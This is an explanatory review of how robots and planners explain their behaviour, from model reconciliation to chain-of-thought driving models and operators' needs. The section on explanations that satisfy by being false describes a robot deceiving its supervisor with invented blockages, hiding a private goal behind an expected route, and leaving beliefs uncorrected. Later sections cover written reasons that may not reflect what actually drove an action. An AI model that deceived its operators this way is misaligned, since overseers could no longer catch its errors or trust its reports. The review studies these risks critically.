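The robot can instead keep its plan and correct the observer's picture of the robot and its task until the plan makes sense. Chakraborti and colleagues call this model reconciliation. Write *M*<sub>R</sub> for the robot's model and *M*<sub>H</sub> for the observer's picture of it. Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in a model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A plan that is impossible in *M* has infinite cost. The gap between them measures how odd the robot's plan looks:

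gap(*M*) = *C*(π, *M*) − *C*\*(*M*)

The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, so gap(*M*<sub>R</sub>) = 0. The plan puzzles the observer when gap(*M*<sub>H</sub>) is greater than 0. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns *M*<sub>H</sub> into a model *M*′ with a smaller gap, and it is complete if gap(*M*′) = 0. Each correction either adds one statement that is in the robot's model or removes one that is not. The corrections can concern the starting facts, the goal, or the preconditions, effects and costs of actions.

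Suppose a robot can reach a room by three routes. The observer thinks that route A is open and costs 5, that B costs 8 and that C is closed. In fact A is blocked, and C is open but too narrow for the robot, so the robot takes B. The observer thinks this costs 3 more than necessary. The observer's model differs from the robot's in three ways, so there are eight possible combinations of corrections. An observer who learns that C is open, but not that it is too narrow, assumes that it costs 7.

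| What the observer has learned | Best route in the observer's picture |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A (5) |
| "A is blocked" | B (8) |
| "C is open" | A (5) |
| "I do not fit through C" | A (5) |
| "A is blocked" and "C is open" | C (7) |
| "A is blocked" and "I do not fit through C" | B (8) |
| "C is open" and "I do not fit through C" | A (5) |
| All three | B (8) |

The shortest complete explanation, which Chakraborti and colleagues call minimally complete, is "A is blocked". To find it, their program starts from the observer's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. It saves time by first trying corrections that involve the robot's plan or the plan the observer currently expects, since other corrections cannot change how those two compare. Here the observer expects A, so the program starts with corrections that involve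 A.

But if the observer later finds out that C is open, B looks like a mistake again, because C seems to cost only 7. Adding "I do not fit through C" prevents this. With both corrections in place, B remains the best route whatever else the observer learns from the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic. To find the shortest one, the program starts with the robot's full model and looks for the largest set of corrections it can safely leave out. In this example it can leave out only "C is open".

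The same thing can happen with Fetch. A person who doesn't know that the robot has to tuck in its arm sees that step as unnecessary, and "moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to justify it. But if the person then learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, and doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it automatically, the plan seems to lack a step. The monotonic explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

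A robot could avoid the search by listing every difference between the models, but the list may be long and mostly irrelevant. It could instead list only the differences that concern actions in its plan, but in the three-route example that list would be empty, because the observer is already right about B.

The search shortens explanations more in some tasks than in others. Chakraborti and colleagues made observer models by randomly deleting parts of the true model. With ten deletions, one or two corrections were enough in a set of rover problems, and two or three were enough in BlocksWorld, a standard test about stacking blocks. In a delivery task with five deletions, the shortest explanation needed four or all five corrections. The search also slows down sharply as the number of deletions grows, because the program must solve a planning problem for every combination of corrections it tries.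 In BlocksWorld, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three deletions, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

### Do people understand these corrections?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the method in a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot was inside a damaged building, and its human commander was outside with a map from before the disaster.

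In their first experiment, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. The researchers asked 12 of them to make sure the commander would see the route as workable and the best available, and most marked every difference. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most gave the minimally complete explanation. People do give such explanations, then, but they seem to do so mainly when they have a reason to be brief. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared the route's cost with that of a particular alternative.

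In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's routes was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. People who asked for explanations usually judged correctly. They also did well on maps where the explanation showed only that the route would work, which suggests that they were using the corrections and not just deferring to the robot. The results show that people can reason from a corrected map, but the experiment included no false corrections, so it did not test whether people can tell when a correction is wrong. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

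The same experiment put numbers on the choice between explaining a plan and doing what people expect:

| Plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable | 16 | None |

The explicable plan had nearly three times the cost of the robot's best plan, yet people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. In theory, they should not have needed one, because the plan was already the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the requests partly to the game, which rewarded caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners.

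An explanation that arrives all at once can also be hard to absorb. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) split explanations into parts and gave each part just before the action that needed it. They recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated rover while also solving puzzles, and used 94 of the responses. They didn't tell participants at the start that the rover had limited storage or that it had to calibrate its camera. The rover took 30 actions, including two random ones the researchers had inserted, and participants judged which were questionable.

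People judged 85% to 87% of actions correctly with the three versions of step-by-step explanation, 80% when they received the whole explanation at the start, and 75% when the researchers split it up at random. So the benefit came from giving each piece when it was relevant, not from splitting up the explanation. However, the researchers discarded responses from people who failed to identify the two random actions. The scores therefore mostly reflect how often people questioned a sound action, and the study can't show whether explanations made anyone less likely to notice a bad one.

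In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) studied the order of the corrections. They first watched how people chose to explain dangers to somebody trapped in a maze, and trained a program to imitate their preferences. The program learned to avoid orders in which each new fact overturned the listener's plan. The researchers then had 87 new people play the trapped person. Of those who heard the facts in the learned order, 26 out of 27 found the right route, compared with 41 out of 48 with a random order and 8 out of 12 with the facts ordered by distance from the start. These groups are small, and the difference between the learned and random orders could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the learned order reduced effort. On a combined workload score, where lower is easier, people averaged 42 with the learned order, 52 with the random one and 58 with the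 one based on distance.

### What a planner's explanation depends on

These experiments gave the robot an exact copy of what the person believed, but a real robot has to guess. If it wrongly assumes that the observer already knows about the blockage on route A, it will not explain why it chose B. The 2017 method also assumes that the observer can find the best plan as reliably as the planner can, but the people who asked about explicable plans evidently could not.

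Model reconciliation can be faithful as well as convincing when the robot's explicit model did produce its behaviour. In the example with three routes, both facts in the monotonic explanation caused the decision. If engineers delete "A is blocked" from the robot's model, the planner chooses A. If they delete "I do not fit through C", it chooses C. Deleting "C is open" changes nothing, and the explanation correctly omits it. The shorter explanation, "A is blocked", is true but omits one of the two causes.

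None of this applies to a learned policy that has no explicit model. Engineers can later build a model that fits what the policy did and draw explanations from it, but the policy did not use that model to choose its actions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) acknowledges that one could call such reconstructions a form of lie.

A planner's explanation may accurately reflect how it chose the plan and still be false. If a faulty sensor registers corridor A as blocked, "A is blocked" is the planner's real reason for choosing corridor B, even though A is clear. Baier and colleagues list as an open question how a robot should account for events that its model did not capture, such as an unexpected side effect of its own action.

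A language model can make a planner easier to talk to by writing the planner's model from an ordinary description, turning "why not go through C?" into a constraint, and stating the result in a sentence. An optimal planner still guarantees that no plan is better in the model it received, but not that the language model described the building, translated the question or reported the result correctly. An operator can check those steps only if the system keeps the formal model and the formal answer alongside the sentence.

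### Explanations that satisfy by being false

The planner stops searching for corrections when the observer can no longer think of a better plan. The explanation stays true to what the robot believes only because a separate rule requires every correction to come from the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a planner without this rule could deceive people.

Suppose the observer in the three-route example has already discovered that C is open. A complete and true explanation now needs two corrections, "A is blocked" and "I do not fit through C". The false statement "B costs only 4 today" would alone satisfy the observer.

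In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati give a similar example. A supervisor asks a robot in a damaged building for a photograph of the swimming pool and is puzzled by its roundabout route. To justify the route truthfully, the robot has to report rubble in two places. It could instead falsely claim that the door to the pool doesn't exist, or that rubble is blocking it. Either claim requires only one correction to the supervisor's model of the building and leaves the supervisor with no better route to suggest. The robot could even justify a plan that isn't the best in its own model, as long as the false claim makes it look best in the supervisor's.

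An explicable plan can mislead even when the robot says nothing. In another version of the story, the robot takes the route over the rubble because its real goal is to enjoy the pool. The supervisor expects that route, so it gives them no reason to ask why the robot chose it.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that a designer has to program such lies deliberately. Searching for a false explanation also usually means considering many more possibilities than searching for a true one, because the search isn't confined to the real differences between the two models. Sreedharan and colleagues describe ways to narrow it, such as denying only things that are in the robot's model, and suggest that large language models could supply believable falsehoods. Omissions need no special programming, because any robot that looks for the shortest explanation will leave a person's false beliefs uncorrected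 when they don't affect its plan. Those beliefs may still affect what the person does. A rescue commander who hears only that A is blocked will still think that C is closed, and won't send someone who could have fitted through it.

The argument for these omissions and falsehoods is that they can benefit the people who receive them. People often simplify for one another, as when schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. When radio time is short during a rescue, a brief falsehood may get the team moving sooner. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to encourage healthy eating.

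Some people accept this argument. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked 147 people about several rescue scenarios. In one, a team member falsely reports a blocked door because the true explanation would take longer. Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, with about 60% accepting it when a human lied to a robot. When they learned that the teammate would probably find out, the support disappeared unless that teammate was a robot. The survey also described an explanation that was accurate but had played no part in the planning. Only 15% objected to a person giving such an explanation to a human teammate, and support was higher still when a robot gave it. Many people seem not to mind a rationalization as long as its content is true. But participants either imagined telling the lie themselves or judged a robot's lie from outside, so none of them had to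 imagine being the person deceived.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati take the strongest precedent for defending a robot's deception of its operator from medicine, where doctors once routinely hid bad news from patients for their own good. They also explain why support for that practice has declined. Each lie may help, but patients who learn that doctors lie stop trusting them, and then even a placebo no longer works. Patients also cannot consent to a treatment if they don't know the truth about it. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a court held a surgeon responsible for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis. A doctor's deception is also supposed to end once the patient has recovered and can decide for themselves again, whereas an operator's dealings with a robot generally have no such end point.

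The defence also assumes that the robot is right about what will help. Sreedharan and colleagues reply that its sensors may be faulty or its calculation may have overlooked something, and that people may judge a bad result much more harshly if the robot gave them a false explanation than if it made an honest mistake. A false explanation also makes the error harder to catch. A commander who has just walked through A can correct a robot that gives its real reason, "A is blocked", but has no cause to mention A if the robot invents a different reason. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either leave out such deception or get people's consent in advance. But an operator who has agreed to occasional false explanations has reason to doubt the true ones too.

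## How do robots put their reasons into words?

A planner can justify a route with "A is blocked" because that fact is in the model it searched. A learned policy has no explicit list of such facts, so engineers need another way to produce its reasons. They can fill in templates, calculate what would have prevented a failure, have a language model summarise the sensor records, or train the policy itself to write a reason before it acts. The text can be faithful only if it is connected to the process that chose the action, and these methods differ greatly in how closely they connect the two.

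### Templates filled from logs and probabilities

The simplest way for a robot to explain itself is to fill in a sentence template. Some agents keep explicit lists of beliefs and goals and use them to choose their actions. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes how such an agent logs its beliefs, goals and actions. When someone asks about an action, a program finds the log entries behind it and puts them in a sentence. In the paper's example, a boy opened a window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. The program has to choose between such answers because not everything in the log would help the listener. Since the explanation uses the same beliefs and goals that the agent used to decide, the main risk is that it leaves something out.

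A learned policy keeps no such log, so researchers have to infer its goals from its behaviour. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a method that does this for self-driving cars using recorded drives. The researchers sort situations into a limited number of states, then count how often the car took each action *a* in state *s* and which state *s*′ followed:

P(*s*′, *a* | *s*) = P(*a* | *s*) · P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

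They also list desires the car might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and define each as taking a certain action in certain states. The car's "intention" towards a desire is the total probability of all the sequences of states and actions that lead the car to fulfil it.

Suppose a car nearing an occupied crossing brakes in 80% of recorded cases. After braking, it stops for the pedestrian 90% of the time, and it never stops without braking. Its intention to let the pedestrian cross is the probability that it stops, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A template can turn this into "The car braked because it had a high intention to let the pedestrian cross."

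That sentence describes a habit and is based on no information from the car's controller. If the recordings always showed painted lines and pedestrians together, the figure would be 0.72 even if the car had been braking for the lines. The method also can't identify a desire that the researchers left off their list. According to Montese, the number also mixes what the car chooses with what the road allows. A second figure, the highest intention the car could reach if it chose every action to that end, helps to separate them. In this example it is 0.9, so the car's choices account for the gap between 0.72 and 0.9. Still, the method can describe how a car usually behaves and pick out anomalies, such as ignored stop signs, without access to the controller.

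### Finding what would have prevented a failure

When a robot drops something, people often want to know what went wrong rather than why the robot chose that movement. A program can work this out with a causal model of the task, which represents how conditions such as the robot's grip affect the result. The program changes one condition at a time in the model and calculates whether the robot would then have succeeded.

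Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf and the cup falls over. The robot held it off-centre and let go too high. A model estimates a 20% chance of success that way, 40% if the robot had let go lower down, and 90% if it had held the cup by the middle. If the program counts anything above 80% as a success, it will output "The cup fell because I held it off-centre." If neither change had been enough alone, the program would have tested both together.

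This explains why the cup fell but not why the robot gripped it badly, because the model represents the task but not the robot's policy. The program can also give the wrong cause. If the shelf was wet but the model has no variable for that, the program can only choose from the conditions the model includes.

Other agents infer a hidden cause instead of testing known ones. Sado and colleagues describe ARTUE, an agent whose planner predicts the state of the world after each action. When a prediction is wrong, ARTUE reasons backwards from the conditions and effects in its planning model to a hidden fact that would explain the mismatch. For example, an underwater vehicle that drifts off course might infer a current, although a faulty motor could explain the drift equally well. ARTUE then chooses new goals based on the inferred fact. Its explanation can therefore be wrong about the cause of the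 mismatch but still accurately describe why it chose those goals.

### Summarising the sensor records afterwards

Earlier methods for explaining robot failures each covered a narrow set of problems, such as failures to pick things up or failures in two particular pick-and-place tasks. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, tried to cover many more by converting a robot's sensor records into text and asking GPT-4, a large language model, what had gone wrong.

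The REFLECT system identifies the objects in the robot's camera images and how they are arranged ("apple is inside white bowl"). It also labels sounds, such as something hitting the floor. It adds a moment to a written record when the arrangement changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step of its plan. GPT-4 first uses the situation at the end of each step to check whether the step succeeded. If a step failed, GPT-4 receives the record up to that point and explains the failure. In one example, a robot couldn't put a pot on the stove because it had dropped the pot eight seconds earlier. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, GPT-4 looks for a mistake in the plan, such as putting the pot on one burner and switching on another.

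In simulation, human judges found 88% of REFLECT's explanations correct and informative when the robot had failed to carry out its plan, and 84% when the plan itself was wrong. Those figures dropped to 47% and 61% when GPT-4 received the record without the step-by-step questions. The explanations also helped the robot recover. After failures to carry out a plan, a language model planned a successful recovery 79% of the time with the explanation and 42% without it. However, the simulation gave REFLECT perfect object recognition, which a real robot would not have.

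The researchers also tested REFLECT on 30 failures by a real robot arm. A person steered the arm by remote control, imitating a robot that follows a plan, so no policy was making the decisions. REFLECT could still explain these failures because it works only from what happened and what the plan was. For the same reason, it can report that a robot dropped a pot but not why the policy loosened the robot's grip.

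*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a later system, RONAR, which narrates a robot's experience from key events and uses the summaries to analyse failures. The researchers scored an explanation by whether it matched the true cause of the failure, which is again a fact about the task, not the policy. They compared RONAR with REFLECT but ran REFLECT without sound because their robot had no microphone. This probably put REFLECT at a disadvantage, since removing sound had lowered its accuracy by around 20% on failures to carry out a plan.

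### Text tied to the controller, and text that only sounds right

Researchers disagreed early on about whether a robot's stated reasons needed any connection with its controller. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) argued in *Rationalization* that no connection was needed. People often can't say how they made a decision, so they come up with a plausible reason on the spot, and others accept it as some insight into their minds. The researchers proposed that machines do the same, quickly and in language non-experts can follow, with more accurate explanations available when someone needs them.

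In one study, researchers asked 12 people to think aloud while playing Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. They collected 225 pairs of actions and spoken reasons, and used them to write rules that generate similar sentences. A neural network then learned to produce these sentences from a move and the game states before and after it. On three maps, its sentences matched the right rule between 69% and 80% of the time, compared with about 20% or less for always choosing the most common rule. But "right" here means what a human player would have said. In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), the network's input included the frog's position, its latest action and its remaining lives, none of which shows how the agent controlling the frog chose its move.

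Ehsan and colleagues then had 53 people watch three robots and imagine depending on them for food. The robots behaved identically, but one gave human-sounding reasons, one only announced its actions ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. A network trained on other people's thoughts generated the reasons. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons. One participant said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another said its comments let them get into its mind.

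In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to link a car's written explanations to its controller. They trained the controller, a neural network, to predict the car's acceleration and changes of course from dashcam video. It gave each region of the image a weight, called attention, that determined how much the region contributed to the prediction. A second network received the predicted controls and wrote sentences such as "The car slows down because the light is red."

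The researchers built three versions of this second network. The first used the controller's attention directly. The second had its own attention, but training penalised it for attending to different regions from the controller. The third could attend to any region, so Kim and colleagues called its output rationalization. In one clip where the controller was attending to the car in front, the first two versions produced explanations based on that car's low speed, while the third produced the explanation that the car was turning right.

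Three judges then rated the explanations for 250 clips. A majority of the judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations from the penalised version, 64.0% from the free version and 62.4% from the version that shared the controller's attention. The penalised version therefore beat the free version's rationalizations by only five clips, and the version tied most closely to the controller did worse than both. People who see only the video and the sentence evidently have little chance of telling a rationalization from an explanation tied to the controller.

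Kim and colleagues' method was only a partial solution. Attention shows which regions could have influenced the controls, but some of them may have made no difference. The training sentences also came from people who had watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. The researchers acknowledge that those sentences were rationalizations too, because nobody can write down the actual reasons for a neural network's output to serve as the correct answer.

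### Embodied chain of thought

In all these methods, the text comes after the decision or from outside the policy. Many newer policies generate text first and then act. They are vision-language-action models (VLAs), learned policies built on a language model that take in images and text and output actions. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make a language model control a robot arm, engineers divide each dimension of the arm's movement into small ranges (256 in OpenVLA, an open-source model) and give each range a token. One movement of the arm takes seven tokens, one for each dimension.

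Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model of this kind to write a fixed series of notes before those seven tokens. Language models already did better on many problems when they wrote out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. The researchers added steps about the robot's body and surroundings:

| Step | Example for "put the carrot in the red bowl" |
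|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot in the red bowl. |
| Plan | Go to the carrot, grasp it, go to the bowl, let go. |
| Current sub-task | The carrot is in the gripper, so go to the bowl. |
| Movement | The bowl is to the right, so move right. |
| Gripper | Its position in the image, in pixels |
| Objects | The name and outline box of each object |

Nobody had recorded reasons for the 60,000 demonstrations in the training data, so the researchers used software to add them. One model described the scene and another located the objects. The movement step came from the arm's recorded motion over the next four time steps. Google's Gemini model then received the instruction, the description and the movements, and generated a plan and reasons to fit them. The policy therefore learned from reasons that another model had generated using data on what the arm did next.

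The notes improved performance. Each model ran 314 trials on a real robot arm, split between two camera positions. With the camera in its usual position, the model that wrote notes succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 44% for OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations without notes. With the camera in a new position, the success rates were 64% and 30%. A version that wrote only about sub-tasks reached 48% in both positions, so much of the gain came from the notes about objects and movement.

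The notes also helped people find mistakes. One robot was asked to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer, which it had labelled as a screwdriver in its notes. An operator reading the notes could guess that the robot had misidentified the object rather than missed with its arm. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write one plan and then carry out a different action, although they found that the notes and actions often agreed closely in practice.

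Some evidence also suggests that the notes affect the robot's actions. On the hardest tasks, where the model succeeded only 32% of the time, a person could interrupt once with a comment such as "the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the notes to match, and the robot continued with the corrected notes for five steps. This raised the success rate by 48 percentage points, and models without notes benefited less from similar comments. New text can therefore change what this robot does, but this doesn't show that the text it writes for itself causes each of its ordinary movements, since a correction contains information the model lacked or had got wrong.

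### When the text lags behind the action

Writing the notes takes time because they increase the output for each movement from 7 tokens to about 350. When Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, ran such a model on a single graphics card, each step took about five seconds. They noticed that most of the text hardly changed between steps, and on average only 8% of the plan was new. Their system therefore keeps the old text and generates all the notes and the movement at the same time, each based on the notes from the previous step. A faster version sends the movement to the arm without waiting for the notes, which it updates in the background. This cut the time per step to 0.7 seconds, and the success rate in simulation rose from 70% to 78%.

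However, the text a reader sees alongside a movement is no longer the text the movement was based on. Often this makes no difference, because a plan to pick up a banana stays the same for many steps. But object positions can change quickly, and Duan and colleagues suspect that outdated notes explain why the faster version scored 75% on tasks that depended on those positions, compared with 83% for the version that waits.

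*AutoMoT* (2026) describes a driving model that runs its reasoning and its control at different rates by design. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about seven metres in half a second, so a reason that is half a second old describes a noticeably different scene from the current one. An accident investigator would need to know which version of the reasoning text the controller had when the car braked.

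### From text to path in three driving models

Driving models that write before they act differ in how the text can reach the controls. AutoVLA keeps everything in a single sequence. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVLA*, explain that the model receives images from three cameras, a navigation instruction such as "turn left", and the car's speed, acceleration and past actions. It writes a description of the scene, the important objects, what other road users are likely to do and what the car should do. It then outputs the path as more tokens, each standing for one of 2,048 short movements. The probability of each token *x*<sub>i</sub> is

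p(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub><i</sub>, *C*, *I*, *S*)

where *x*<sub><i</sub> is everything the model has written so far, *C* the camera images, *I* the instruction and *S* the state of the car. Each movement can therefore depend on the text, but also on the images and the car's speed.

Alpamayo, from the chip company NVIDIA, has a separate part for producing the path. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a vision-language model first writes a "chain of causation" that links something in the scene to a driving decision, for example "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps." A diffusion decoder, which works like the diffusion policies described earlier, then generates about six seconds of acceleration and steering. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the language model stores a set of numbers for each word it writes, and the decoder attends to both these numbers and the image features.

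The numbers that the language model calculates for a word can contain more information than the word itself. The images are part of the model's input, so its numbers for "pedestrian" may encode how far away the pedestrian is and how fast they are walking. The decoder could use this information even though readers of the sentence can't see it.

ORION compresses the text much further. Its language model answers three rounds of questions about the scene, the objects in it and the driving decision. *ORION* (2025) explains that the model then generates a planning token, and a separate planner produces possible paths from that token. Manalu and colleagues note that the planner receives the numbers that make up the token, not the written answers. The answers can influence the path only if the token preserves their meaning, and nobody can check whether it does by reading the token.

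| Model | How the text can affect the path | How the scene can affect the path without the text |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Movement tokens follow the text in one sequence | Each movement token also depends on the images and the car's state |
| Alpamayo | A diffusion decoder attends to the numbers stored for each word | The decoder also attends to the image features |
| ORION | A planning token compresses the language model's work | The language model also uses image features to produce the token |

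### Two paths from observation to action

All three designs share the same basic structure:

```
               ┌──►  written reason  ──┐
observation  ──┤                       ├──►  action
               └───────────────────────┘
```

On the upper path, the model turns what its cameras detect into a reason, and the reason affects the action. On the lower path, which the *o* at the far right of the equation in the first section represents, the observation affects the action directly. Because of this direct path, a model can write a sound reason that did not affect its action.

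Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing and the car in front of a self-driving car brakes. The self-driving car's model writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", and the car slows. The sentence is true and gives a good reason for slowing, but the model may have planned the car's path based entirely on the brake lights in front.

A model trained to write out its reasons may still ignore them when choosing how to move. In its first stage of training, AutoVLA minimises the sum of two errors, one for predicting all the tokens in the training example, including the text, and one for predicting the movement tokens alone. Neither error measures whether the movement depended on the text. If the images and the car's speed are enough to predict how the human driver moved, the model can keep both errors low without using what it wrote.

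AutoVLA could also learn to rely more on its written reasons than on the images. The larger model that wrote its training reasons received the driver's real action as a hint, so those reasons point clearly to the action that follows. "Slow down" in the text may then be an easier clue than anything in the images. The design alone therefore doesn't show whether the model's actions depend more on the text or directly on the images, and researchers who tested this found large differences between models.

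Engineers can't remove the lower path, because a sentence doesn't contain enough information to drive by. "Slow down for the pedestrian" doesn't give the distance to the crossing or the angle of the road. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, point out that things with different meanings in language can also call for the same driving response. For example, a driver has to steer around both a rubbish bin and a broken-down car.

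Some models learn to act with little or no written reasoning. In its fast mode, AutoVLA writes only a short stock phrase before the driving path, and its later training penalises unnecessary reasoning. In *Thinking VLA*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm model that writes its next sub-goal, generates a picture of what the scene should look like afterwards, writes how to get there and then moves. During training, the researchers randomly left out the written parts so that the robot could later skip them to save time. Such a model must be able to act on the lower path alone. This makes it harder to assume that the action depends on the text, though the text may still affect the action when it is present.

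### What developers say the text offers

In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA lists three benefits of written reasoning. It could improve safety, because the model can consider alternatives and other software could check its reasoning while the car is driving. It also gives people reasons they can read and provides more information for training. NVIDIA argues that the reasoning should be a working part of the system, not just an addition for readers, and that stated decisions should directly shape the car's path.

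The paper's results are mostly about driving. On difficult cases, the model predicted paths up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only paths, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often. NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to make the reasoning agree with the driving, and agreement rose by 37%. But a model can get that reward either by driving as it wrote or by writing what it was going to do anyway, and the text affects the driving only in the first case.

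Nguyen and colleagues describe a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, with a stronger language model, more training data and further reinforcement learning aimed at this agreement. Manalu and colleagues write that the earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, had no reinforcement learning, but NVIDIA's paper reports using it. NVIDIA may have released a different model from the one in its paper, in which case the 37% improvement might not apply to the version that outside researchers tested.

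The robot arm researchers make more modest claims. Zawalski and colleagues say their notes let users and researchers find mistakes and correct them in ordinary language. Lu and colleagues say that people can inspect every intermediate step of their model, including the predicted picture. An operator could check the forecast by comparing that picture with what the robot then does, even if the written reason had no effect on the robot's actions.

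Tang and colleagues at NVIDIA are more cautious in their survey of 130 driving methods than the company is in its paper on Alpamayo. They agree that people can read written reasoning, compare it with traffic rules and use it to give passengers explanations. But they say its main weakness is its connection with the action, and warn that text can look like reasoning when a separate planner or decoder produced the action. Both Alpamayo and ORION carry this risk.

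The survey also suggests that readable reasoning may not last, because many newer methods use it only during training and then replace it with something faster. One model, OneVL, uses six internal vectors in place of sentences. It scored 88.8 on a planning test, compared with 88.3 for written reasoning, and took about a third less time, so an engineer choosing on performance would pick the vectors, even though an operator can't read them.

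Software that checks the reasoning during a drive, as NVIDIA proposes, could catch some failures. If the text reads "stop" and the planned path continues through the crossing, comparing the two would reveal the conflict. *Counterfactual VLA* describes a driving model that partly checks itself by writing out its planned manoeuvres, predicting their possible results and revising them before acting. But comparing the text with the path would not catch a car that stops for the brake lights ahead while citing the pedestrian, because both indicate a stop.

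## What do bystanders and operators need to know, and does telling them help?

An accurate explanation can still be useless if it answers a question the person didn't have or comes too late to act on. Designers therefore need to know what people want to ask, when they want to ask it, and whether the answers help, which is separate from whether people like them.

### When people want an explanation

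In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos of robots in seven kinds of situation, including successes, errors and tasks the robot was unable to do, and indicated how they wanted the robot to respond. An explanation of the robot's actions was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded. Other responses, such as an apology or a request for help, suited far fewer situations.

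People seem to want explanations largely because they are surprised. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 students and academics rated how much a robot's behaviour surprised them and indicated whether they wanted an explanation. They wanted one mainly in surprising situations, and preferred short explanations that stated what the robot intended.

People may still want a robot to explain a failure when its movements reveal the problem. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how much the robot's movements revealed about the problem and whether it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in every version, but their questions depended on how the robot moved. They wanted to know why it had disobeyed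 if it shook its head without moving its arm, and what it was trying to do if it kept moving its arm.

The results of a later study, *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), seem at first to contradict these. The study showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. Fewer than 10% were "why" questions. Participants also rated the importance of their own questions from 1 to 5, and "why" questions averaged 3.58, the second lowest of 12 categories. Questions about possible problems, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", averaged highest, at 4.01. The gap is modest, and no category averaged below 3.5.

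The two studies probably disagree because they showed people different things. Most of the robots in the 2025 study were doing chores successfully in demonstration videos, so viewers had little to be surprised by. When a robot is working well, people seem more interested in what it would do if something went wrong.

People also prefer to hear about a problem early. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared explanations that a robot gave before a failure with those it gave afterwards. Participants rated the earlier ones as more timely and easier to understand. University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased people's trust in self-driving cars if they came before the car acted, but did little if they came later (DBusiness, *Report: Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*).

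### What passers-by want to know

Unlike the owner of a household robot, a person who meets a robot in the street may not know what it is for. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) analysed videos and interviews from a trial of two trash barrel robots in New York City. People wondered whether the robots were a commercial product, an art project or public infrastructure, and the answer would have changed how they treated the robots. They also thought about how other people would react and what such robots might mean for society. Explaining a single movement, such as why a barrel had turned left, would not have answered these questions.

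Many passers-by don't want to ask anything. In the campus study *Peek into the `White-Box'*, most people walked past a robot that needed help without noticing it, and most of those who noticed it turned their heads to watch and kept walking. Adding an animated flagpole did not significantly increase the attention the robot received. Adding a sound made more people look, but did not significantly increase the number who did more than look.

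A pedestrian in front of a car has a much stronger reason to pay attention, but mainly needs to know whether the car will stop and stay stopped.

### What operators want to know

An operator needs to know why the machine acted as it did, what it can still do and what to do next. Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped in the road. If a pedestrian is crossing, the operator can wait. If dirt is covering a camera, the operator needs to know whether the car can still pull over by itself and whether it needs permission to do so. The message "I have stopped for safety" would be true in both cases, so it would not help the operator decide what to do.

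People's questions also depend on how much they saw. In the study by Wachowiak and colleagues, 36% of the questions about written reports were about details of what the robot had done, compared with 16% of the questions about videos. Like someone reading a report, an operator who returns to a robot after it has finished may need a record of events before a list of reasons.

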